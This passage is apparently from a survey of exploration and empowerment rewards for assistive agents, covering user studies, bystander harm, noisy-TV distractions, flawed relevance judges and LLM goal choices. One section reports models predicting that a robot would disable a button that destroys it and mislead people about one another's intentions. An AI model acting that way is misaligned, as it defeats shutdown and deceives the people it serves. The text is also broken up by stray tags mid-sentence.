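| Untrained, at most 10 tokens per suggestion | 15.6% | 53.7% |
| Trained to write the next 20 tokens | 9.7% | 16.5% |

The last assistant learned from the same programs as Empower but always continued for 20 tokens, so choosing where to stop made a large difference. The programmer accepted the 10-token suggestions far more often than Empower's but solved fewer problems with them, so acceptance rate is a poor measure of help. The comparisons were all between assistants, so they don't show how much the programmer gained from having an assistant at all.

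In the user study, 18 people worked on a Python problem, first alone and then with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant used Empower with a looser threshold, η = 4, and the other was untrained and limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which. Of the participants, 78% said they would prefer to use Empower (p = 0.015). They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant, and later deleted 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion, compared with 12.9. Empower's suggestions seemed more relevant to 61% of participants, but that difference was not statistically significant.

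Empower made about 208 suggestions per person and the other assistant about 333. People accepted slightly fewer suggestions with Empower, roughly 17 instead of 21, but had far fewer to reject, which probably explains much of their preference for it. The study measured how people felt and what they edited, and it doesn't show that they solved more problems.

A kitchen robot could follow the same rule by bringing out the pans that every recipe needs and letting the owner choose the recipe.

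### What happens to everyone else

All these methods increase one person's control, but the owner may not live alone. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested what happens to a bystander, someone who shares the space but whom the assistant isn't trained to help. They count the bystander as disempowered if

D = J_bystander(reference assistant) − J_bystander(trained assistant) > 0

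where J is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over an episode, and the reference assistant acts at random.

They generated 400 small grid worlds, each with a user, a bystander, an assistant and movable boxes. In 100 worlds for each level of ability, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal. The table shows how often the bystander lost control:

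| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants harmed the bystander by pushing a box toward its goal and then standing on the goal. Others narrowed a passage and stayed in it, or repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was nearby. In some worlds the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no reason to go there. These cases count as disempowerment, even though the assistant only failed to help, because a random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident.

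The results therefore count more against serving only one person than against empowerment in particular. Goal inference did at least as much harm as empowerment, and significantly more in the last two rows. The researchers suggest that goal inference treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the empowerment calculation already assumed the bystander would move at random.

One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in another 110 layouts, including 106 where the user's assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new reward increased the bystander's control in 52% of those and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced how often the user reached their goals. A user may accept this for the sake of a partner or child, but somebody has to decide how much weight to give each person's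 control.

### Control over things that don't matter

Empowerment also counts options that nobody wants. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) compare it with how likely a person is to attain each of several possible goals by pursuing it, and with goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about the person's goal from what happens. They prove that a strong ability to attain goals guarantees some goal revelation, and that empowerment is always at least as large as goal revelation. But high empowerment doesn't guarantee high goal revelation, and goal revelation doesn't guarantee a strong ability to attain goals.

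Their first counterexample can be pictured as two control panels for a person with four possible goals and three time steps. One panel has seven lights unrelated to the goals. At each step the person can flip one light or do nothing, which allows 8³ = 512 different histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The other panel has four buttons that each achieve a different goal. The person can press one button at one of the three steps, or press none, which allows only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment would choose the panel of lights, where the person can't achieve any goal. Its preference for that panel grows without limit as lights and steps are added.

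The second counterexample shows that goal revelation isn't a safe target either. Two buttons each produce the intended result 90% of the time and otherwise fail. If the robot swaps the wiring, the person gets the wrong result whenever they would have got the right one. The outcome reveals the person's goal equally well either way (0.9 bits), but the chance of attaining it drops from 90% to 0. The proof assumes that the person keeps pressing the old button, though a real user would soon notice such a simple swap.

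ESR is partly protected against the first problem because it measures the influence that people actually exercise, so lights that everyone ignores add nothing to the reward. It isn't protected against the second, because swapping the outcomes doesn't change how much we can learn about them from the user's action.

Such failures may be less common in ordinary situations. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In 58% of them, the state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation. Otherwise the difference was usually small, since the state with the most goal revelation had more empowerment than about 98% of states on average. But every outcome in these environments was a possible goal, so they contained no useless options like the many possible arrangements of cutlery in a kitchen.

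### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose measuring power as the ability to attain many possible goals:

I = log₂ of the sum over goals g of C(g)^ζ

where C(g) is the probability that the person would attain g if they tried, with a discount for delay. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and they suggest 2. If the person can attain any of k goals with certainty, I is log₂ k. Unreliable options count for less. Two certain goals are worth log₂ 2 = 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each are worth log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0.

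This measure ranks both pairs of panels correctly. It gives the four working buttons 2 bits and gives no credit for the lights or the swapped buttons. The robot doesn't need to know the owner's present goal, but the designer has to judge which goals belong on the list. If every pattern of lights is listed as a separate goal, the useless panel scores higher again. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot could exploit the choice of list.

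For several people, Heitzig and Potham combine the individual values as

P = −log₂ of the sum over people h of 2^(−ξ · I_h)

where a larger ξ gives more protection to the people with the least power. Suppose two people have 1 bit each and ξ = 1. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so P = 0. If one of them loses that last choice between two options, their term rises to 1 and P falls below 0, however much the other person gains. In a household of three, large enough gains for the other two could still outweigh the loss. Setting ξ to 2 prevents this for up to three other people. This is a stronger safeguard than the plain sum, which allows one person's gain to make up for any loss to another.

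The proposal also allows for human error. A robot that maximises ordinary empowerment would offer as many options as possible, but people make more mistakes with long menus. In a simple model, the best number of options is about

(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

where β measures how reliably the person picks what they want. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six. In another model, a patient person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the robot asks for one confirmation before it acts.

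Some of the predicted behaviour is less welcome. The robot would usually leave a pause button working but disable a button that destroys it, because its destruction would end its help for good. It might also mislead people about one another's intentions if that helped them coordinate. These predictions come from very simple models, but an owner who wants a reliable off switch should protect it with a separate rule, like the rule against breaking glasses.

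### When the user's control is the right target

User empowerment suits a robot whose owner hasn't given it a task or changes plans too often for it to keep up. The robot can unlock doors, clear a blocked hallway and keep tools within reach, which are useful for many purposes. User empowerment is also a sensible fallback when a wrong guess about the user's goal would do more harm than slow help, as in the grid world where the assistant blocked the true goal.

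For a definite goal such as clearing the dishes, a task reward is better than empowerment. Empowerment may even work against the goal, because shutting the dishwasher door reduces both the robot's and the owner's control over the plates. In a more serious example from Myers and colleagues, a family that decides to have a child will have fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them for that reason.

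Many owners fall between these cases because they have likely goals but no fixed one. Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment to the robot's other rewards, which again requires choosing a weight that doesn't override the task. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each possible goal by how likely the person is to have it, and updating the weights as the robot learns more. The robot would keep many options open at first and later concentrate on the most likely goals. This approach seems more promising, but they have not tested it.

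User empowerment can't replace curiosity, however. A robot that has never turned a key can't know that doing so would give its owner access to six more rooms. It still needs curiosity to try the key. The effect on the owner's control can then determine which discoveries are worth practising.

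## Noise and other distractions under steering

The curiosity that makes a robot try a key can also keep it watching television static, because it can never learn to predict the static. A relevance reward helps if it draws the robot toward the dishes, but it strengthens the distraction if the television shows something that looks relevant.

### Noise that is always on and noise the robot can switch on

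Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer (2020), in *GRIMGEP*, trace the noisy-TV problem to a 2007 article by Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer. The idea of rewarding learning progress instead goes back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the next observation as

o′ = g(s′, a) + noise

where g is the part the agent could learn to predict. As the noise grows, prediction error and novelty mostly measure the noise. It comes in two forms. With state noise, the television is already on, and the robot can only look at it or look away. With action-triggered noise, the robot holds the remote control, and each press brings up a new random picture.

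Some remedies for noise that the agent can't affect fail when its actions trigger the noise. One older method, ICM, predicts only the features of an observation that help identify the agent's action. This leaves out a television that runs by itself, but it can still include a picture that appears when the agent presses a button, because the picture depends on that action.

### Disagreement between models

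Ensemble disagreement should handle both forms, because the models' predictions of static eventually converge. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with noise that depended on the agent's actions. All the methods it compared used the same world-model software, and the agents received no task reward. In three noisy grid worlds, agents using ICM, Random Network Distillation (RND) or one of two other rewards almost never completed the task, while agents using ensemble disagreement kept succeeding.

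Their own method, CIG, also corrects a waste in ordinary disagreement rewards. Suppose the robot plans to pull the dishwasher door twice. Both pulls earn the full reward, although the first would already answer most of what the second could. CIG subtracts the overlap:

r = log(disagreement + noise level − overlap with earlier steps in the plan)

With a disagreement of 1 for each pull, a noise level of 0.1, and a similarity of 0.9 between the two patterns of disagreement, the overlap is 0.9² / 1.1 = 0.74. The amount inside the logarithm then falls from 1.1 for the first pull to 0.36 for the second. CIG led to more successes than plain disagreement in all three noisy grid worlds.

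In another comparison relevant to steering, Joseph and colleagues multiplied the disagreement reward by a bonus for observations that were new within the episode. In the grid worlds, disagreement alone had withstood the noise, but the product failed almost completely. On a noisy button puzzle, the product covered more than any other method, which they can't explain. Still, multiplying a robust reward by a fragile one doesn't guarantee a robust result.

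The models in an ensemble disagree about noise until they have seen enough of it, so their disagreement is immune to noise only after that point, although Joseph's team describe it as immune by construction. In a test by Hou and colleagues, described below, noise reduced an ensemble agent's coverage by a third.

### Subtracting the predicted noise

Another approach is to estimate the noise and deduct it. In AMA, a method from 2022, a network predicts the next observation and also how much that observation will vary:

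r_intrinsic = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖² − λ · Σ(s, a)

where Σ is the predicted variance and λ sets how much of it to deduct. If static has a squared error of 1.0 and the network has learned that its variance is 1.0, the reward with λ = 1 is 0. If the network still puts the variance at 0.6, the robot earns 0.4 per step for watching.

The network may also count a prediction error as noise when more training would reduce it. If it can't yet predict how the dishwasher rack slides, for example, the subtraction may remove the robot's reward for learning how.

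### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues avoid estimating the noise. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), rewards the agent when its predictions improve, and it uses two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. An error model predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update, and learns this from a short list of recent errors. The reward is

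r_intrinsic = expected previous error − current error

with both errors measured as the logarithm of the mean squared error. If the error for the dishwasher door was 0.36 before the update and is 0.22 now, the reward is ln 0.36 − ln 0.22, or about 0.5. Static has an error of 1.0 both times and earns 0. Because of the logarithm, what counts is proportional improvement: a fall from 0.036 to 0.022 earns just as much.

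Hou and colleagues use an expected error rather than keeping the old dynamics model and running it on the same observation. They prove that a comparison with one particular earlier model can give a negative reward even when the data were informative.

They also prove a link to information gain (IG):

r_intrinsic ≥ IG / c

where c is a positive constant. The reward is zero when the information gain is zero, and under a further condition the reverse holds as well. The proof assumes independent Gaussian noise, and it assumes that how well a model fits the data depends only on its mean squared error. A television that jumps between photographs doesn't satisfy the first assumption.

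Hou and colleagues call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality doesn't establish monotonicity. It allows two experiences with IG/c values of 0.1 and 0.2 to receive rewards of 0.5 and 0.3, which gives the less informative one the larger reward. The case for LPM therefore depends mainly on experiments.

The first experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's reward for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 training steps. AMA's rewards took about 400 steps to do so and differed between the two transitions until then. EDT, which rewards observations unlike earlier ones in the episode, kept giving higher rewards for the random digits.

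The second was a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 states, where agents explored without a task. LPM did best in both noisy versions. With a wall of random pixels in the middle room, it covered 1,434 states on average over ten runs, and when standing idle replaced the camera image with a random photograph, it covered 1,340. Without noise, EDT came first with 1,276, just ahead of LPM at about 1,269. Oddly, LPM covered more states with the noisy wall than without it, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

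The Mountain Car task, in which a car has to get out of a valley, provided a harder comparison. The researchers added an action that replaced the observation with random numbers, and measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent covered over five runs:

| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 77% | 67% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91% | 61% |
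| EDT | 82% | 54% |
| RND | 46% | 28% |
| AMA | 33% | 13% |
| ICM's learned features | 91% | 13% |

Noise hurt LPM the least, but LPM's lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is smaller than the variation between its own runs. Without noise, the ensemble explored considerably more than LPM. LPM is the better choice for a robot that will certainly encounter noise, while the ensemble suits a quieter environment where the designer has the resources to run several models.

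The Atari test included the games' own scores as a task reward. Here too, idling produced a random photograph in the noisy versions. LPM scored highest in four of six settings (three games, each with and without noise). With noise, its score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. The method that did best in the ordinary version of Space Invaders scored zero in the noisy one.

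### Goals that depend on luck

Agents that set their own goals can also get distracted by noise. An agent that looks for novel goals may pick "make the television show this picture", which it can't do reliably. Kovač and colleagues sort the images an agent has seen into groups and measure how much its success in each group has recently changed. The agent uses this progress to pick a group, then picks a novel goal within it. Novelty still guides exploration, but only among goals the agent seems able to learn.

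Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, had a simulated arm choose among types of goal, some of which involved moving cubes beyond its reach. It picked type i with probability

ε / N + (1 − ε) · |LPᵢ| / (sum of |LP| over all types)

where N is the number of types and ε the share of random choices. With four possible types, four impossible ones and ε = 0.2, the impossible types get 10% of the practice, compared with 50% if the arm chooses at random.

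This works well for goals that always fail, but the program can mistake luck for progress. If the kitchen's remote control picks at random from ten channels, "television on channel 7" succeeds 10% of the time whatever the robot does. When the program compares two batches of ten tests, their success rates will differ by 10 percentage points on average. Because the program takes the absolute value, it counts every such difference as progress, so channel 7 can outrank a plate goal on which the robot is slowly improving. With batches of 100 tests, the average difference falls to about 3 points.

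How much protection is worth adding depends on the distractor. In *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces* (2018), modular goal choice, where the agent chooses among types of goal, brought no advantage when the distracting object barely moved.

### What a good exploration reward should prefer

LPM's justification depends on information gain, so it matters whether information gain itself leads to good exploration. Viteri and colleagues tested this with their alarm machine, where an agent either inspects the alarm or plays with a display from which it can learn nothing.

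Their criterion is whether one policy's history can substitute for another's. A program receives the first policy's history and must generate histories with the same probabilities as the second policy would. It must do this to any required accuracy in every possible world, without being told which world is real. The first policy may take longer to collect its data.

The program can turn an inspecting agent's record into a substitute for a playing agent's by generating the digits and colours from the known rule and copying the alarm observations. It can't do the reverse, because after 1,000 silent steps the alarm might ring at the next step or never, and the program can only guess what inspection would have revealed. Its error is 1/2, or (1 − s)/2 if the policy inspects with probability s.

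The three kinds of reward that favour the display do so for different reasons:

- **Visit counts.** With the display off, almost every observation is a 0. After 63 zeros, the next earns 1/√64 = 0.125. An active display keeps producing four different labels, and one that has appeared eight times still earns 1/√9 = 0.33.
- **Prediction error.** The reward here is surprise, −log₂ of the probability that the agent gave to what it saw. Each random colour yields 1 bit forever, although the agent knows the odds exactly.
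- **Empowerment.** Two buttons select between two digits, which gives the agent 1 bit of control whenever the display is due to respond. With the display off, it has none.

Information gain normally favours inspection, but not if the agent adds up its gains forever without discounting. Every policy then earns 2 bits in total, because an agent that just waits becomes ever more certain that no alarm is coming. Viteri and colleagues prove that this failure can't occur if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability at the start. Any strict improvement in exploration then earns a higher total.

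The agent's choice also depends on how the designer measures changes in its beliefs. In a second example, one option reveals four unknown bits at once, and another reveals three of them one by one but never the fourth. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. If the reward is instead the sum of absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 possibilities, the first option gives 1.875 and the second gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The agent would choose the second option, even though it learns less, because its beliefs change more often.

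The researchers then compared objectives on 22 classes of small invented worlds, each containing four or eight possible worlds. They calculated good policies from the known rules rather than by training. After three steps, policies that minimised the average error in reproducing other policies had a lower worst error on four-step targets than policies based on the Brier reward, which is closely related to information gain, in 18 classes. The worst errors were equal in two classes and higher in the other two. With five steps, policies chosen to minimise the largest error could reproduce six reference policies to within 0.02 in 16 classes. Policies based on information gain could do this in 8 classes, those based on visit counts in 5, and random actions in 4.

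At four steps, though, the Brier reward did better than either of the new objectives. In an earlier benchmark with ten classes, the new objectives never beat Brier and failed the test the researchers had set in advance. The researchers also designed parts of the later study after looking at the cases. The results are stronger evidence for using information gain instead of visit counts than for using the new objectives.

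Like the other curiosity signals, the criterion doesn't account for what the user wants, so reproducing experiences with cutlery counts as much as reproducing experiences with dishes. Viteri and colleagues also define a score that is a weighted sum of errors across many targets. In principle, a user could give the dishes more weight without setting anything else to zero. Nobody can use this score directly, because no general algorithm can compute it.

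### When the noise looks relevant

A relevance reward is a good defence against static, because no sensible judge would rate static highly. But if the kitchen television shows a cooking programme, the picture changes unpredictably and is full of plates, pans and people loading dishwashers. A judge that scores single images might give it 0.8, close to the 0.9 it gives the robot's own dishwasher. The values in the table are invented, and the cupboard stands for something useful that the robot hasn't explored.

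| Situation | Relevance | Prediction error | Learning progress | Relevance + error | Relevance + progress | Relevance × progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking programme | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Dishwasher, still learning | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.40 | 0.45 |
| Dishwasher, mastered | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| New cupboard | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

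When the exploration reward is prediction error, the robot watches television. Reducing the weight on curiosity helps only if the weight falls below 0.13. If the television showed static, which has no relevance, any weight below 1.15 would be enough. The programme's apparent relevance cuts the largest safe weight to about a ninth, and a weight that low leaves the robot little incentive to explore anything else.

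Learning progress reverses the order while the robot is still learning about the dishwasher, which then earns 1.40 to the cupboard's 0.80. Once the robot has mastered the dishwasher, both exploration rewards are gone and only standing relevance remains, the reward for just being somewhere relevant. The dishwasher still earns 0.90 and the cupboard 0.80, so the robot stays at the dishwasher, like SENSEI's agent beside the chest. A noise-proof curiosity signal can't prevent this, because the reward that keeps the robot there comes from the judge.

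Multiplying relevance by learning progress solves both problems in this example. The programme and the mastered dishwasher get no reward, so the robot moves on to the cupboard. But this method works only if the exploration reward is robust. If prediction error replaced learning progress, the programme would get a reward of 0.8 and the dishwasher 0.2.

SENSEI's switching rule also needs a measure of uncertainty that fades for noise, because the rule raises the weight on uncertainty in places that look interesting. If the measure were prediction error, the weights from SENSEI's chest task would give the programme a reward of 0.25 × 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.2 and the dishwasher 0.45. SENSEI uses ensemble disagreement, which should fade as the models learn to agree about the programme. A designer who replaced it with a prediction-error reward to save compute would lose that protection.

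### Few direct tests

Experiments that combine noise with steering are hard to find. The noisy Atari games had a task reward but no relevance judge, and most other tests of noise have neither. The closest comparison is in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025), where agents had to cross a four-room maze. In one room, an extra coordinate changed at random at every step.

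One agent earned a reward of 2 at the goal plus an RND novelty bonus with a weight of 1. The other used SGCRL, which has no bonus. SGCRL learns a representation in which states that tend to follow one another are similar, and the agent heads for states that resemble the goal. Almost all states resemble it at first, but when the agent explores a place without finding the goal, that place comes to resemble the goal less, and the agent becomes less likely to head there.

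Over 300,000 steps, the RND agent spent two to four times as much of its time in the noisy room, even after it had found the goal. It visited 91% of all combinations of position and noise value, while the SGCRL agent visited 36%. Although the noise wasted exploration, it lowered the RND agent's success rate by only about 11%, from 90%, and the SGCRL agent's by about 8%, from 98%.

A second version replaced the noise with a dimension that the agent could control but didn't need. The RND agent explored 65% of that space and the SGCRL agent 40%. Less exploration is better for a user with one fixed goal, but if the user's goals may change, some of the space the SGCRL agent left unexplored could have been useful.

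These results suggest that relevance should fade as the agent explores a place without finding what the user wants. They don't isolate the effect of steering, because the two agents used different learning algorithms. The noise also looked nothing like the goal, so the cooking programme case remains untested.

### False reward from the relevance judge

The judge can be a source of noise itself. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied models that compare an agent's behaviour with a written instruction and reward it for a match. To find out which mistakes matter most, they replaced the model with simulated judges in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. All the agents in this table also had an RND bonus:

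| Judge | Learning score (area under the reward curve) | Agents that reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 100% |
| Perfect | 0.61 | 100% |
| Also gives small rewards near the right place | 0.18 | 73% |
| Ignores the order of instructions | 0.05 | 17% |

A perfect judge helped a little, but the two flawed judges were worse than having no judge. The judge that rewarded near misses sometimes rewarded the agent for falling off a cliff beside its target. The judge that ignored order rewarded it for walking to the door without the key. The agent kept going back to the door, and curiosity didn't break this habit within the time allowed. In the kitchen, a judge that ignores order might reward the robot for shutting the dishwasher before putting anything inside.

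A judge's accuracy on test data is a poor predictor of this risk. In the game Crafter, 98% of the matches that one trained judge reported on test data were correct, but agents that learned from it still did badly. During training, the agents reached situations unlike the test data, where the judge was wrong more often.

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose, BiMI, pays only once for each instruction, and only when the judge is confident:

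r = max(1 − p, 0) if the score passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise

where p is how often the judge has recently reported that instruction as fulfilled. If it reports "plate in the rack" at 30% of steps, a new report earns 0.7. If a cooking programme triggers the report at 95% of steps, the reward drops to 0.05. The single payment also removes the incentive to hover.

Adding BiMI to a novelty bonus raised the score in Montezuma's Revenge from 0.174 to 0.267 with one judge and 0.279 with another. In a grid world it made almost no difference. In Crafter the bonus alone did much better, scoring 19.7 compared with 11.0 and 13.1 when BiMI was added. Giving rewards cautiously only limited the harm from using a judge there.

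Other researchers have taken similar precautions. The robot-learning system *VLAW* (2026) counts an attempt as successful only if its judge gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, because plain yes-or-no answers overestimated success. In *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (2023), scores for how well a video matched an instruction fluctuated even while an expert was completing the task. The method therefore used the scores only to guide early exploration, not as the final objective.

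False rewards can also be easier to earn than correct ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a language model trained on questions whose answer key consisted entirely of the original model's own mistakes. Because the model already tended to make those mistakes, it earned 149% more reward on average than when it trained on correct answers, so the reward alone would have made the training look unusually successful. Its choices also became less varied, with 9% lower entropy.

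## Checking relevance judgements against people

A relevance judge can get facts wrong, for example by rewarding an agent that only came close to the right place, but it can also be wrong about what people care about, which is harder to notice. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to classify tasks as too boring to practise, and SENSEI's agent explored whatever GPT-4 judged interesting. *OMNI-EPIC* argues that a model trained on internet text has absorbed people's sense of what is interesting. In its user study, 50 people's verdicts on whether agents had completed their tasks matched the system's 72.7% of the time, but the study didn't test the assumption about interest.

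### Choosing which potion to brew

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared what people and language models choose to learn when nobody tells them what to learn. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 175 people played an alchemy game with six potions. The player has to discover each potion's recipe, which is two or four ingredients in a fixed order. Some recipes build on others, so learning one can help with another. On every turn, the player picks a potion, tries some ingredients, and sees whether the flask fills.

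Players had 12 practice turns with assigned potions, then 144 turns in which they chose freely. Afterwards, they took a surprise test on all six recipes, plus two new ones that they could work out from the others. They got no extra pay or course credit for learning recipes, so any learning was largely out of interest.

Five language models played a text version, 50 times each. One of them, Centaur, had been trained on psychology experiments to imitate people. The researchers measured the variety of each player's choices by their entropy:

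H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of turns spent on each potion. A player who always picks the same potion scores 0, and one who picks all six equally often scores ln 6, or 1.79. Spending half the turns on one potion and a tenth on each of the others gives 1.50.

| Player | Entropy of choices | Picked the same potion again | Correct while learning | Correct in the surprise test (six known potions) |
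|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.67 | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 35% | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 93% | 7% | 16% |

People tended to work out one recipe after another and then rehearse them in rounds. GPT-5 typically found one recipe that worked and kept brewing it. Its median test score was 17%, the score for knowing one of the six recipes. Claude mostly stuck to a single potion without finding its recipe, while Centaur switched often and learned little. Gemini came closest to people, but it learned all six recipes in nearly every run, whereas people's results varied widely.

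Averages hid some of the differences between Claude and people. On average, Claude chose the easier two-ingredient potions 62% of the time, and people chose them 61% of the time. But the rate in Claude's median run was 100%, compared with 63% for the median person.

Prompting helped only a little. When the researchers asked three of the models to reason step by step, Qwen's entropy rose to 0.73, still less than half of people's, and GPT-5's fell to 0.04. Gemini's rose to 1.70, close to the human figure, but it rotated through the potions more than twice as often as people did. Telling the models to act like the students in the original experiment left GPT-5 at 0.08 and made Gemini rotate even more. Replacing the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words changed little, except that Claude learned better in the acrobatic version. GPT-5.4, which played on a copy of the web page that people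 had used, had an entropy of 0.30.

### What the gap means for a filter

These models chose goals for themselves, while OMNI asks a model which goals someone else would find boring. A model that keeps brewing the same potion might still call it boring if asked. GPT-5 also played with minimal reasoning effort, and newer models may choose differently. The study therefore doesn't show that OMNI's labels were wrong, but it does show that a model's choices need testing even if it writes fluently about human interests.

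If a judge shared these preferences, a filter would make them much more harmful. GPT-5 picked two-ingredient potions 93% of the time. A filter with the same preference would label the four-ingredient potions boring, and OMNI's near-veto would then leave the agent almost no practice with them. Asking the same model again probably wouldn't help, because its runs were similar.

The order of the options matters too. In every run, Claude's favourite potion was the first on the list. Anyone who gives a judge a list of tasks should shuffle it and check whether the answers change.

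Human behaviour is also not always the right standard, since Gemini learned more of the recipes than people did. Molinaro and colleagues say the danger is not knowing where, or by how much, a model's choices differ from people's.

### Ratings of problems and games

Studies that collect ratings test judgement more directly. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, had 63 people and 12 language models rate how interesting and how difficult they found 18 maths problems. Each model's average ratings predicted between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. When the researchers split the people into two groups, one group's averages predicted 72% of the variation in the other's, so the best models did about as well as another group of people. The set was small, though, and included a problem as easy as "What is 28 + 13?", which may have made agreement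 easier.

The models' ratings of interest also tended to follow their ratings of difficulty. For the reasoning models, each rating predicted at least 90% of the variation in the other, compared with an average of 47% for individual people. A judge like that would keep sending an agent to harder tasks, whether or not they were more worthwhile.

Agreement also did not carry over to problems written by language models. The best judge's ratings of these problems correlated with people's at only 0.34, accounting for 11% of the variation, and even that could be due to chance. This is a concern for self-play systems, where models write almost all the problems the judge rates.

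A more capable model can agree less with people. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 121 new board games from more than 450 people. GPT-5's estimates of a game's fairness were closer to the mathematically correct answer than those of OpenAI's earlier o3, but further from people's estimates. Agreement with people about how fun a game would be rose and fell from model to model. A user who upgrades the judge should therefore test it against people again.

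### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

The other possible stand-in is a formula. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested three formulas by having 24 adults and 26 children play Crafter for up to 20 minutes. The players learned what the buttons did but had no goal and saw no score. The researchers also trained agents on an entropy reward, a novelty reward inspired by information gain, or a reward for staying alive and unlocking achievements such as collecting wood.

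They then calculated three quantities from everyone's play:

- **Entropy** is the variety of states the player visited, using the same formula as for the potions.
- **Information gain** is based on how often the player has tried an action in a given state. The Nth try adds ln(1 + N) − ln N, so the first adds 0.69 and the tenth about 0.10. The result is an average per step.
- **Empowerment** is how much control the player's actions gave over the next state, estimated from what the player had actually tried and added up over all states.

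A state consisted of what the player was facing, what they were carrying, and any recent rise in health, food, water or energy. The researchers left out steps that only moved the player.

Five scores measured progress: the average share of achievements unlocked per episode, the share ever unlocked, the share of the map visited, how completely the player worked through the levels of the achievement tree, and how deep into the tree they got. Adults beat both curiosity-driven agents on all five. The agents needed more than 100 times as many steps to reach similar performance. Only the agent rewarded for achievements matched adults on any score, and it did so only on the average share of achievements per episode.

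People with higher entropy and empowerment also unlocked more achievements. Information gain was not consistently linked to achievements, perhaps because a player can increase it by pressing every button everywhere, even though most presses do nothing. This is weak evidence against information gain in general, because the measure counts attempts rather than how much the player's beliefs changed.

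In both people and agents, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may be the better guide early on and control the better one later. A designer could try this with

r_intrinsic = (1 − w) · r_novelty + w · r_empowerment

and raise w from 0 towards 1 once the entropy of visited states stops growing. The kitchen robot would first open every cupboard and later practise controlling what it had found. The researchers didn't train an agent this way.

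The two curves support the idea less strongly than they appear to, because the formulas tend to produce this pattern. Suppose a player visits every state equally often and has 1 bit of control in each. With 8 states, entropy is 3 bits and total empowerment is 8 bits. With 64 states, entropy is 6 bits and total empowerment is 64 bits. A player who discovered states at a steady pace would therefore produce a flattening entropy curve and a straight, rising empowerment line without any change in motivation.

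### Why the correlations don't settle it

Some of the link between these quantities and progress also follows from how they are defined. Collecting wood for the first time both unlocks an achievement and creates a new state, because it changes what the player is carrying. Prior skill could raise all the numbers together, since more than half of the adults and about three quarters of the children had played Minecraft. Among ten children who talked to themselves while playing, those who named goals more often also unlocked more achievements, but this may be because children who know what to do next are more likely to say it.

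Even if an objective does cause people to explore, it may not work as a reward for an agent. By the researchers' measure, the agent trained to maximise entropy ended up with less entropy than the other trained agents. For empowerment, the study added up control over every state a player had visited, so players had to explore to score highly. The usual empowerment reward is based on control in the present state, so an agent can collect it by staying where it is, as the empowerment agents in the grid worlds did.

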